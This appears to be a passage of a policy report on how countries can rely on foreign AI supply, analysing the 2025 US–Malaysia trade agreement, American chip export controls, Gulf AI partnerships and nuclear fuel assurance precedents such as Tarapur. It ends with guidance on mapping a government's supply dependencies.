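President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its main text contains the words "Malaysia shall" more than 40 times and "the United States shall" three times. The three American duties, none of which concerns AI, are to apply an agreed tariff rate, to work with Malaysia on defence trade and to consider financing investment there. Malaysia mainly traded market access for lower tariffs, which explains much of the imbalance, but several of its duties would affect how its hospitals buy and regulate AI.

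Article 2.2 deals with product standards. If an American company sells an X-ray machine with built-in AI that meets American standards and has passed the American approval process, Malaysia would have to let it in without further certification. The agreement gives Japanese manufacturers no such right, so an American machine could be quicker and cheaper to introduce. A hospital could still test the machine on its own scans before using it, because the article governs what Malaysia may require at the border. The article covers only goods, so it probably does not apply to a model the hospital uses over a network.

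Article 3.2 commits Malaysia to ensuring data transfers "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections". The agreement does not define a trusted border. If Malaysia required private hospitals to store their scans in the country, it could argue that local storage was an appropriate protection. The United States could reply that the rule banned transfers Malaysia had agreed to ensure. The CPTPP's exception for legitimate public policy goals gives Malaysia a clearer defence.

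Article 3.3 requires Malaysia to consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Malaysia does not need U.S. consent, but a later article gives Washington a strong bargaining position. If Malaysia makes a new preferential economic agreement with another country that threatens those interests, and talks do not resolve the issue, the United States may terminate the U.S.–Malaysia agreement and bring back the 24 per cent tariff it announced for Malaysia in April 2025. Neither article specifies who decides which interests are essential. Malaysia has no matching right to be consulted when the United States negotiates with others.

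Article 3.4 bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. That phrase probably covers a model's weights. The article also bars Malaysia from making American companies buy or favour a particular technology.

The article has broad exceptions. It does not apply to government procurement, so the health ministry can insist on code or weights when it buys a service. A private hospital can negotiate for source code in its contract. Malaysia can also require access to software that keeps critical infrastructure working, make a company change its code to comply with the law, and adopt measures to protect the stability of its financial system.

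Another exception lets a regulator obtain source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, but it does not mention weights. If a model missed a tumour and the regulator wanted to examine the model's weights, the company might argue that the exception covers only code. The regulator could answer that an investigation is not a condition of doing business, so the ban does not apply to it. A regulator that expects to need weights would be wise to ask for them in the purchase contract.

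### Following American export controls

Article 5.2.1 goes furthest, requiring Malaysia to cooperate on existing multilateral export controls, align with all unilateral American controls "in force", and ensure that its companies do not "backfill" them by supplying what American companies may not. Malaysia would do this through its own regulatory process, so it would keep some say over the method and timing.

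The text does not specify whether "in force" means the controls that existed when the two leaders signed or those that exist at any later time. The second reading seems more natural, since export controls change often and a fixed list would soon be useless. But it would let the US government extend Malaysia's duties by changing its own regulations. Malaysia could then have to help enforce a rule that restricts chip sales to Malaysian companies.

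The article's next paragraph concerns companies on American restriction lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Huawei. Malaysia must cooperate "with a view to" restricting its nationals' transactions with listed companies. The Entity List mainly restricts sales to those companies, but the clause refers to transactions in general, which could include buying Huawei's chips. The duty is fairly soft, though, because Malaysia must only cooperate towards such restrictions, not achieve them, and only in a way consistent with its own law.

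Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports of a good or service from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with an equivalent restrictive effect or agree a timetable for doing so. An American import ban on a Chinese hosted model could therefore lead to a Malaysian ban. The clause refers to a "shared" security concern, so Malaysia might resist by arguing that it did not share the American concern.

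The United States has good reason to want such clauses. A licence requirement achieves little if a buyer in a neighbouring country can resell the chips, and American investigators have limited powers in Malaysia. Malaysia had accepted part of this argument before it signed, when in July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country.

### What Malaysia could expect in return

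Article 5.2.4 is the closest the agreement comes to a promise about chips. If the United States determines that Malaysia is cooperating on shared security issues, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it applies its export controls. The US government therefore decides both whether Malaysia has cooperated and whether to act on it. If the ministry applied for a licence for its 1,000 Blackwell chips, the United States could refuse without breaking the agreement, even if Malaysia had met every American request.

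A stronger clause might have obliged the United States to approve licences for public hospitals unless it found a specific risk of diversion. The agreement lets either side request "reasonable modifications", so Malaysia could ask for something similar. The United States would have to consider the request in good faith but would not have to agree.

Each government relies mostly on its own power to enforce the agreement. Under Article 7.4, a government that thinks the other has broken the agreement can review its terms and act under its domestic law. It must first notify the other side and seek consultations "when practicable". No panel or court decides who is right. The rule is the same for both countries, but the United States can raise tariffs on a large share of Malaysia's exports, while Malaysia has much less to withhold.

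The same article leaves each side free to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices or to protect its economic or national security. Even the tariff rate, Malaysia's main gain, is therefore not a firm ceiling.

Either government can end the agreement without giving a reason, with 180 days' written notice. That would give exporters some time to adjust to a new tariff, but it does not protect the ministry against losing chips, because the agreement includes no commitment to supply them.

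### Signed but apparently not in force

The Malaysia-US trade agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. Malaysia had not ratified it by 23 June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would assess the agreement and involve members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). There is no clear sign that Malaysia has ratified it since, so it is probably not yet in force.

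Both governments nevertheless treat the agreement as a standard for each other's behaviour. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18 per cent on Malaysian goods over excess production. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that the office was considering up to 25 per cent if it found the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Malaysia replied that total tariffs should not exceed the agreed 19 per cent. Johari said the two sides had until the first quarter of 2027 to negotiate (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027*, 2026).

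The United States can therefore press Malaysia to honour commitments that probably do not yet bind it. Malaysia can likewise appeal to the 19 per cent tariff rate, but it would have trouble enforcing it even if the agreement were in force, because Article 7.4 allows extra tariffs against unfair trade practices.

### How Malaysia answered the chip rule

On 16 November 2026, just over a year after Malaysia agreed to align with American controls, BIS announced that most advanced chips for Malaysia would need a licence. This does not appear to breach the agreement, which is probably not in force and contains no promise to supply chips or keep licence rules unchanged. Article 5.2.4 would have allowed, but not required, BIS to treat Malaysia more favourably. Malaysians may reasonably feel that their cooperation earned them little, but their complaint would be about the terms they negotiated.

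The government responded cautiously at first. On 18 November, Johari asked for clarification of the licence requirements and the rules for selling data-centre services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The same day, Malaysia told data centres that they must comply with the rule (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The country had much to lose from a confrontation because its data-centre industry had attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021.

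Anwar gave a fuller answer in parliament on 1 December. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States. He rejected any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump this at a meeting in Manila.

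Anwar's answer does not quite match the rule. The licence requirement covers advanced chips going into Malaysia, but he was talking mostly about chips that companies make there and export. He may have been describing a separate demand in the negotiations or combining several issues. Either way, the health ministry would still need a licence for its 1,000 chips.

He also said Malaysia would accept the condition on American companies because it had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and he pointed to investors such as Nvidia and Google, which has a $15 billion project in the country. This looks like the influence without threats that Hirschman described. Anwar still set a limit, which the United States had not publicly tested by early December.

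Malaysia can also object formally by submitting comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is accepting them for 60 days after the rule's publication, until about 18 January 2027. The rule already applies during the comment period.

### What "ironclad" means for the UAE

The UAE has received much more than Malaysia. Chavez traces its arrangement to a 2024 agreement in which Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, set terms for handling American technology. The later US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership added security standards, audits and joint oversight by the two governments. The Trump administration promised the UAE continued access to American chips as long as it kept to the security terms. Officials called that promise "ironclad" after the partnership's first working-group meeting in spring 2026.

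In July the United States turned part of the promise into regulation. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, its affiliate Core42, and the local operations of American companies such as Amazon and xAI, can now obtain advanced chips without a licence. An Emirati government hospital could therefore order its own chips without a US licence, while a private hospital would apparently still need one unless it was on the approved list.

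The UAE gave several things in return. When the partnership began in May 2025, the White House said that the UAE would align its national security rules more closely with American ones, and would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting at home. The Commerce Department gave broader reasons for the July regulation, including the UAE's help against Iran and its allies, its "key role" in the war that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* treats the chips as a reward for military aid.

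Most dependent countries could not copy the UAE's arrangement. Malaysia also offered alignment with American controls and agreed to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years, "to the extent practicable", but it has no comparable military relationship to offer. The UAE's access also rests partly on a political friendship, which could weaken even if its data centres passed every audit.

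The word "ironclad" has no effect by itself in American law. Chavez points out that the promise is neither a law nor a general pledge against cut-offs. The July regulation gives considerably stronger legal protection because exporters can rely on it without applying for permission, but BIS can amend it as quickly as it changed the rules for Malaysia. Officials would find it embarrassing to abandon a promise they had praised so publicly, and that may protect the UAE better than the regulation does.

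The promise is also limited to chips. A hospital in Abu Dhabi with all the processors it needed could still have lost access to Fable 5 in June. The November rule's controls on large-scale rentals to Chinese companies also apply to Emirati operators.

### Saudi Arabia and Pax Silica

Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. The White House described it as giving the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. The Commerce Department then authorised exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and G42, provided both met security and reporting requirements.

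A company can plan a data centre around an authorisation for a fixed number of chips, which makes it easier to rely on than a statement of friendship. But the authorisation does not oblige the United States to approve later orders, or replacements once the first chips wear out. Chavez notes that, under existing rules, the government can also revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

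Pax Silica is mainly about cooperation between countries that each control part of the supply chain. In November 2026 ten countries signed a related statement, the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

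Singapore's case suggests that signing the declaration does little to guarantee supply. The article on the declaration appeared on 16 November, the same day that BIS, according to Morrison Foerster, filed the rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. The UAE, which also signed, had received licence-free access four months earlier, so membership evidently did not determine how the United States treated either country. Membership may still help in less visible ways, for example by giving a country's officials regular contact with the people who decide on licences.

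### Huawei's offer and Malaysia's two systems

Malaysia is also planning a two-billion-ringgit (about $480 million) government AI system to gain more control over national data. In September, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported that the country was considering Huawei's chips but had not announced a supplier. Choosing them would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have officially preferred Chinese AI chips to American ones, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting. The year before, American officials had warned against buying these chips. A person familiar with the Malaysian government's discussions said it regarded the choice as purely commercial.

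Beijing does not seem to have promised Malaysia anything about future supply, and it could refuse to license replacement chips. The United States could also affect deliveries, because its controls limit Huawei's access to foreign manufacturing tools. A ministry that chose Huawei to escape American leverage would escape only some of it and would also depend on China. Huawei's chips still perform well below Nvidia's.

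In late October the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, telephoned Anwar to ask for a role for American companies in the project, which Washington did not want to leave to Huawei. On 9 December, Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026) reported that Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. Rubio argued that Malaysia should make room for American companies in the project, just as it had let Huawei take part in its second 5G network after the Swedish company Ericsson had won a contract there.

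According to *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a summary of the same Bloomberg report by the Chinese news site ifeng, Rubio proposed a group led by IBM that included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. The United States offered $50 million, about a tenth of the original project's budget. Malaysia was unhappy with the request but decided to accommodate it. Neither account mentions a threat to cut off supply, so this looks more like inducement and diplomatic pressure than coercion.

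Ifeng reported, citing unnamed sources, that American chip restrictions would not affect the American-backed system. This is the closest Malaysia has come to an assurance of supply, but it covers only one project. It may just reflect the November rule's exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, in which case Malaysia would be renting the computing power and taking on the risks of renting.

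Officials were still working out how the two systems would operate together and which government data each would hold. Their decision will largely determine whether two systems make Malaysia safer. If each could take over the other's work, a cut-off by either supplier state would do limited damage. If hospital records were on one system and tax records on the other, Malaysia would have two strategic dependencies instead of one, and either supplier state could disable the services that rely on its system.

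### Should American export deals be statecraft or sales support?

The American AI Exports Program could offer more countries the kind of deal that Malaysia is discussing, though it is not clear whether the programme is paying for the IBM-led system. President Trump created the programme by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the Commerce Department selects which ones to support. The government can then help with diplomacy, loans, loan guarantees and other finance. The order requires the packages to comply with American export controls, so selection does not exempt a customer from future restrictions.

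*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the programme should be a tool of economic statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that companies would make anyway. On that view, subsidising a sale to a rich customer that already wants American chips makes little sense. The money would do more in a country such as Egypt, where Huawei is competing to build a government AI data centre and the Trump administration has been working on a rival bid. Foreign customers might get a better offer from this competition, but they might also end up with a subsidised system that is expensive to leave.

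Chavez is more concerned with what the customer can rely on. He wants each supported deal to bind both the government and the companies. The deal would limit the government's powers to cut off service and obtain data, and would commit companies to features that most of them already sell, such as keys that only the customer holds and practical ways to move to another supplier. Most foreign customers would continue to buy through ordinary commercial channels, but Chavez hopes that terms tested in the programme would eventually cover them too.

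The US government has reasons to hesitate before giving a firm assurance, which could prevent it from reacting quickly if a customer diverted chips or misused a model. Chavez would therefore allow exceptions for serious breaches. American officials may also prefer to keep their leverage, particularly over countries that might otherwise turn to China.

The two approaches are partly compatible, because a country that trusts American supply has less reason to choose Huawei. They conflict over how easy it should be to switch suppliers. If the aim is to keep a country's ministries on American technology, a contract that helps them switch works against it. But such a contract is worth more to a buyer than a subsidy that covers a tenth of the price.

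## Can a promise of supply bind the state that makes it?

A buyer that negotiates better terms than Malaysia did still has to judge whether the supplier state will keep them. The legal form of a promise matters because some forms are much easier to undo than others. Governments have been promising each other nuclear fuel since the 1950s, and their record suggests that what the supplier state would lose by breaking a promise matters at least as much as its legal form.

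### How hard is each kind of promise to undo?

The table ranks American promises from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Form of the promise | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Official's statement | The official or a successor | Another statement |
| Executive order | The president | A signature |
| Contract with a company | The company, or the US government | Paying damages, or an order that overrides the contract |
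| Treaty | Usually the president; Congress can also override it at home | Formal notice, or a conflicting law |
| Statute | Congress | Votes in both houses, and normally the president's signature |

In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump cancelled it the day he returned to the White House, as Chavez recalls. A later president could just as quickly cancel an executive order that promised foreign hospitals continued access to AI.

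Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, its business and government customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

A treaty binds the state, but American courts generally give treaties and statutes equal rank and apply whichever came later. If Congress passes a law that conflicts with a treaty, the United States breaks its promise to the other country, but its officials must follow the new law.

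A statute is the strongest of these promises because it can take a power away from the president. Since 1988, American sanctions law has barred the president from using its powers to block trade in "informational materials". In 2020, judges relied partly on that limit when they stopped the Trump administration from banning TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. But the limit does not bind Congress, which in 2024 passed a separate law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

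Most assurances about AI are near the top of the table, and the powers to stop supply are in statutes at the bottom. Chavez calls this "permanent power, temporary restraint". Suppose each new president has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the previous one's promises about AI supply. A promise then has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of surviving three changes of president. The power to stop supply stays in force unless Congress repeals it.

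Chavez therefore wants Congress to eventually limit cut-offs by law, so that customers no longer have to rely on promises such as the "ironclad" one to the United Arab Emirates.

The ranking means less in China, where the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. No Chinese institution could hold the leadership to a statute it wanted to ignore. A ministry that buys Chinese AI would have to rely mostly on Beijing's interest in keeping its customers.

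### What trade law lets a state decide for itself

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's (WTO) main treaty on goods, generally forbids members from banning or limiting exports. A government that stops chip sales to another member therefore usually needs an exception. Article XXI lets it take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action relates to nuclear materials, to arms and military supplies, or to a war or "other emergency in international relations".

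For decades, governments disagreed about whether anyone could review a state's use of this exception. A WTO panel first ruled on the question in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods that crossed its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to judge a security measure, and the United States, though not a party to the dispute, took a similar view. The panel disagreed, ruling that some questions were for the state to decide and others were for the judges.

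| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith |
| Is the measure necessary to protect them? | The state |
| Does one of the listed situations exist? | The panel, on the facts |
| Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, using a test that is easy to meet |

The panel held that an emergency meant something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability, and that ordinary political or economic disputes were not enough. The further a situation was from war, the more precisely the state had to explain which interests it was protecting. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly met the test.

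A cut-off meant to make Malaysia repeal a tax on technology companies would probably fail the panel's test. A licence requirement meant to keep chips from the Chinese military would be much more likely to pass, even if it also delayed a Malaysian hospital's order. Cases that combine the two motives would be the hardest, because a panel can hardly tell how much each motive mattered.

Even a country that wins its case may gain little. In 2022 another panel found that American steel and aluminium tariffs were not a response to an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the idea that a panel could review its security decisions, and appealed. Because it had blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, there was no one to hear the appeal, and the ruling never took effect.

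Trade law has worked better when a state has not invoked national security. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained in 2012 about China's limits on rare-earth exports, which China defended as a conservation measure. China lost the case in 2014 and dropped its export quotas the following January. When it restricted rare earths again in 2025, it cited national security.

These cases are also slow. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for the panel's report, and the WTO does not normally award compensation for past losses. Hosted models and cloud services come under a separate WTO treaty on services, which has a similar exception and covers only the services each member has agreed to open. The CPTPP and the USMCA give a panel even less to review, because their security exceptions do not list the situations in which they apply.

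### How India lost its American nuclear fuel

In 1963 the United States made a 30-year agreement to fuel a nuclear power station that India planned to build at Tarapur, near Bombay. American officials wanted to assure foreign operators of a long-term supply of fuel, and this agreement was the first to do so. The United States also lent India up to $80 million towards the station's two American reactors. The text of the agreement is in *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's record of hearings in Congress.

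The United States promised to sell all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a ceiling of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope whose fission produces most of a reactor's energy. India promised to use only American fuel, to open the station to inspection and to keep the fuel out of weapons. It could extract plutonium from the used fuel only if both governments agreed that the safeguards would still work. India also agreed to hold no more fuel than one full loading plus whatever both sides thought necessary for smooth operation.

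The agreement therefore limited India's two best protections against a cut-off, which were a second supplier and a large stock. It did give India a good legal argument, because the suspension clause did not cover a change in American law. The clause let the United States suspend the agreement if India broke the safeguards terms and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, not from Tarapur, though the reactor probably used some American heavy water. India called the explosion peaceful. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which, after a grace period, limited most nuclear exports to countries that put all their peaceful nuclear activities under international inspection. India refused to do this unless the nuclear powers did the same.

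Deliveries had slowed even before the new law. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, blamed changes in American procedures since 1975, according to *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a record of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. By September 1978 the operators were running the reactors at reduced power to save fuel. A year later, they had almost no fresh fuel left.

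The American nuclear regulator decided in May 1980 that it could not license two more shipments of nuclear fuel to India, about 38 tons in total. President Carter overrode it. In hearings printed as the U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the administration argued that a refusal would damage America's reputation as a reliable supplier. A Senate attempt to block the fuel failed by 46 votes to 48, ThePrint reports. India received one of the two shipments, but the other had not arrived by October 1982.

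No court settled whether the United States was entitled to suspend supply to India. Narasimha Rao argued that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement that had "the force of a treaty". The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* argues that the United States was entitled to suspend supply because India was already in breach when it refused to accept lasting obligations and maintained that it could use the plutonium as it liked after 1993.

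India also had some leverage. It said it would keep its promises only as long as the United States kept supplying fuel. Henry Rowen of Stanford told the Senate that Tarapur's used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, which he called "a kind of hostage". American officials feared that India would extract the plutonium and expel the inspectors. They also knew that the Soviet Union had offered to supply the fuel.

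In July 1982 the United States proposed that France replace it as supplier, with the rest of the agreement unchanged. France then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993. *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), from the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, records Narasimha Rao rejecting that demand. India and France announced a deal that November.

France supplied the station until 1993. Frontline, an Indian magazine, reports that China then supplied about 30 tonnes and Russia 50 tonnes in 2001, with more to follow in 2006. It also reports that India developed a mixed fuel that partly replaced enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* reports that Washington called the 2001 delivery a violation of Russia's commitments to other nuclear suppliers and asked Moscow to cancel it. The United States had a serious reason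 to object, since India had tested more nuclear weapons in 1998, but from India's point of view, the United States had cut off its fuel and was now trying to block the replacement.

Spare parts created a second dependency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983) describes an American promise to supply safety-related parts if India could not get them elsewhere.

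Under the 1963 agreement, the United States delivered more than 200 tons of fuel, and the agreement gave Carter a reason to overrule the regulator. But it did not secure punctual deliveries or stop Congress from changing the terms. The station kept running because other countries could make the fuel and because Washington still wanted the inspections that India had promised in return. A hospital that gives only money for an AI service has no similar promise to withdraw.

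India asked for more when it negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s. *India Gets a Deal*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the American government's promises to ask Congress to amend the laws that stood in the way and to support an Indian fuel reserve that would last through any interruption in supply. But in September 2008, President George W. Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments and not legally binding. The reserve was probably the more valuable concession, because India would not have to trust anyone to deliver fuel it already held.

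### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps a reserve for countries in India's position. Its bank in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2019, holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation* puts the donors' contributions at $150 million, which should cover the bank's costs for about 20 years.

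The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets conditions set by the agency's board, which represents member governments. According to the IAEA, these are:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a nuclear power plant;
- the country cannot get the fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way;
- the agency has found no diversion of declared nuclear material and has no unresolved safeguards issue with the country before its board;
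- the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency.

The country must also pay the full cost of restocking the bank.

The agency owns the uranium. Rauf (2015) explains that some supplier states wanted a say over where their uranium went, but the agency's staff insisted on buying it without such conditions, arguing that a bank that needed a supplier's consent could not give a credible assurance. The bank's location in Kazakhstan created another dependency, because the country is landlocked and the planned rail route to a port crosses Russia. The bank therefore depends partly on Russia keeping the agreement it signed to let the shipments through without interference.

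In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's inspectors, criticised an early version of the plan that excluded commercial disputes. Goldschmidt doubted that the director general could judge whether a supplier had stopped deliveries for political or commercial reasons. The agency does not know the terms of private fuel contracts, and arbitrators can take years to decide who broke one. The final conditions refer more broadly to exceptional circumstances, so the director general must still use judgement.

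The bank would not have helped India in 1980, because it requires the same comprehensive inspections that India had refused. It protects a country that follows the international rules but has fallen out with its supplier.

AI is much harder to keep in reserve than uranium, which stays usable for many years. Developers often replace a model after about a year, so a bank that kept a current model for 20 years might have to restock about 20 times. It could not store computing time, so it would need working machines, which would age even if no emergency came. It would also have to provide supplies much faster than a uranium bank, because a reactor can run for many months on the fuel already inside it, while a hosted X-ray service can stop within minutes.

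Developers also have a better reason than uranium suppliers to refuse. A reactor uses up its fuel, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit and remove the safeguards. An AI bank might therefore do better to run the model itself and give the hospital only the answers. It would still need the developer's permission to hold the weights, and a host country that the supplier state could not pressure.

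### How the United States gave up a way to degrade GPS

President Clinton stopped the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, but the satellites could still degrade it, so a later president could have ordered the practice to resume. In 2007, Chavez notes, the government committed to building future satellites without that capability.

The second decision is much harder to reverse. A president who wanted to degrade the signal worldwide in the old way would need new satellites with the feature built in, which would take years to design and launch. Foreign users would probably notice and have time to prepare.

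When Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in 2000, he said that the American military could still deny the signal in a particular region. The United States therefore gave up a tool that hurt every civilian user, including Americans, and kept a narrower one for use against enemies. It lost little by doing so, and a government will be less willing to remove a capability that it still expects to need.

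For AI, the closest equivalent is to deliver something that keeps working without the supplier. If the hospital has a copy of a model and the machines to run it, the supplier state does not have to promise to keep the service on. Chips without a remote off switch give similar protection, but neither arrangement guarantees access to the next model or the next delivery of chips.

### Trading an AI programme for access

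Some proposals for AI safety treaties would make countries depend even more on supply promises. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and use their control over AI chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards.

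The case for such a bargain is strong if advanced AI could cause disasters that cross borders. A country that stays out of a dangerous race gets many of the benefits without the cost of building its own models, and everyone is safer with fewer developers to watch. But the country gives up some of its ability to manage alone.

A country that closes its own AI programme because a treaty promises it supply weakens its position in later negotiations. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a supplier can demand at most the difference between what a customer has with access and what it would have without it. Suppose access is worth $5 billion a year to a country, and its own programme could still provide AI worth $3 billion a year after a cut-off. The supplier state can then demand up to $2 billion a year. If the country has closed its programme and could replace only $1 billion, the limit rises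 to $4 billion, so the treaty has doubled the supplier state's leverage, even if nobody intended that.

If access stopped, the treaty might free the country to restart its programme. That right would be of little use if its engineers had moved abroad and its chips were three generations old. Iran, by contrast, kept equipment it could use when it lost the benefits of its 2015 nuclear deal. It had agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium to less than 300 kilograms in return for relief from sanctions. Much of the American relief only waived laws that stayed in force, and President Trump withdrew it in May 2018. Iran still had thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so it was able to pass the deal's limits in July 2019.

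The form of the benefits also makes a large difference to what a country is left with when the supplier state stops providing them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to AI systems, and the money those systems earn.

| What the treaty provides | What the country keeps after a cut-off | The supplier state's main worry |
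|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Nothing | Misuse before it can close the account |
| Chips in the country | Working chips for several years | Secret training of banned models |
| A copy of a model's weights | The model, if it has enough computing power | Theft, or removal of the safeguards |
| A share of AI profits | The money already paid | Little, beyond the cost |

The benefits that best protect a recipient country from a cut-off mostly give the supplier state the least control if the recipient cheats. The supplier has reason to worry, since India built its 1974 nuclear device with help it had received for civilian purposes. Hosted access largely solves the supplier's problem, but it leaves the recipient relying entirely on the supplier's promise.

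A treaty could reduce the conflict by trading restraint for benefits in stages. A country might first pause its largest training projects in return for hosted access, and close them only after it received chips or weights that would keep its hospitals and ministries running. The supplier state could still withhold future models if inspectors found a violation. Both sides would therefore have something to lose for as long as the country wanted newer models.

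No such bargain exists yet. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* calls for agreements among like-minded states to guarantee access to AI, and cites the emergency oil reserves that industrial countries agreed to hold after the 1973 oil crisis. Those reserves were useful partly because each country could store its own oil. A country that had closed its AI programme could store only what it had already received.

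## How can negotiators find the dependencies in a draft agreement?

Before a government signs an AI agreement, its negotiators should know which public services would stop, and for how long, if the supply stopped. They can find out by making a dependency map, a table with a row for each layer of each service the agreement would affect.

### Drawing the map

Negotiators can best start by listing public services, because a single contract may support dozens of them. Even this list can be hard to compile. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dutch central government entered the cloud ill-prepared* (2025), Dutch ministries reported using 1,588 cloud services, but for 26 per cent of them they did not know whether the cloud was public, private or mixed. The ministries had not assessed the risks of 84 of their 126 most important public cloud services.

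Officials then trace each service through the six layers of the AI stack, from chips to upkeep. The company that signs the contract may control few of these layers. National telecoms companies often run Nvidia's "AI factories", so a ministry might deal only with a local firm while depending on Nvidia for chips and software. The ministry would also be exposed to American export controls. Meinhardt and colleagues note that these controls delayed Kazakhstan's purchase of its first supercomputer. Officials therefore have to ask each supplier who its own suppliers are, and keep going until they reach companies whose disappearance would not harm the service.

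For each layer, officials record who can stop it, under which law and with how much notice, as well as the replacement time and the cover time. If a developer promises 60 days' notice but its government could stop the service immediately, the safe entry for notice is zero days. Cover time can depend on the season. A tax office can postpone audits for weeks in August but can tolerate almost no interruption just before returns are due, so officials should record the shortest cover time of the year.

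The time needed to replace a service depends on what counts as a replacement. The Dutch tax administration is moving much of its digital workplace to Microsoft's cloud, and Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud* reports that a minister told parliament no suitable European alternative met the requirements. If a replacement had to meet them all, the replacement time would be unlimited. The tax office would surely accept a worse service in an emergency, so it helps to record separate times for restoring basic and full service.

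The last step is to sort the rows by who can cut off access, first by company and then by state. European financial regulators have done something similar with the registers of technology contracts that banks and insurers must keep. In November 2025 they used the registers to name 19 technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to the EU's financial system. No single bank could have compiled that list from its own contracts. A ministry also has only its own contracts to work from, which is a good reason for one office to keep the map for the whole government.

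### Three services in an invented country

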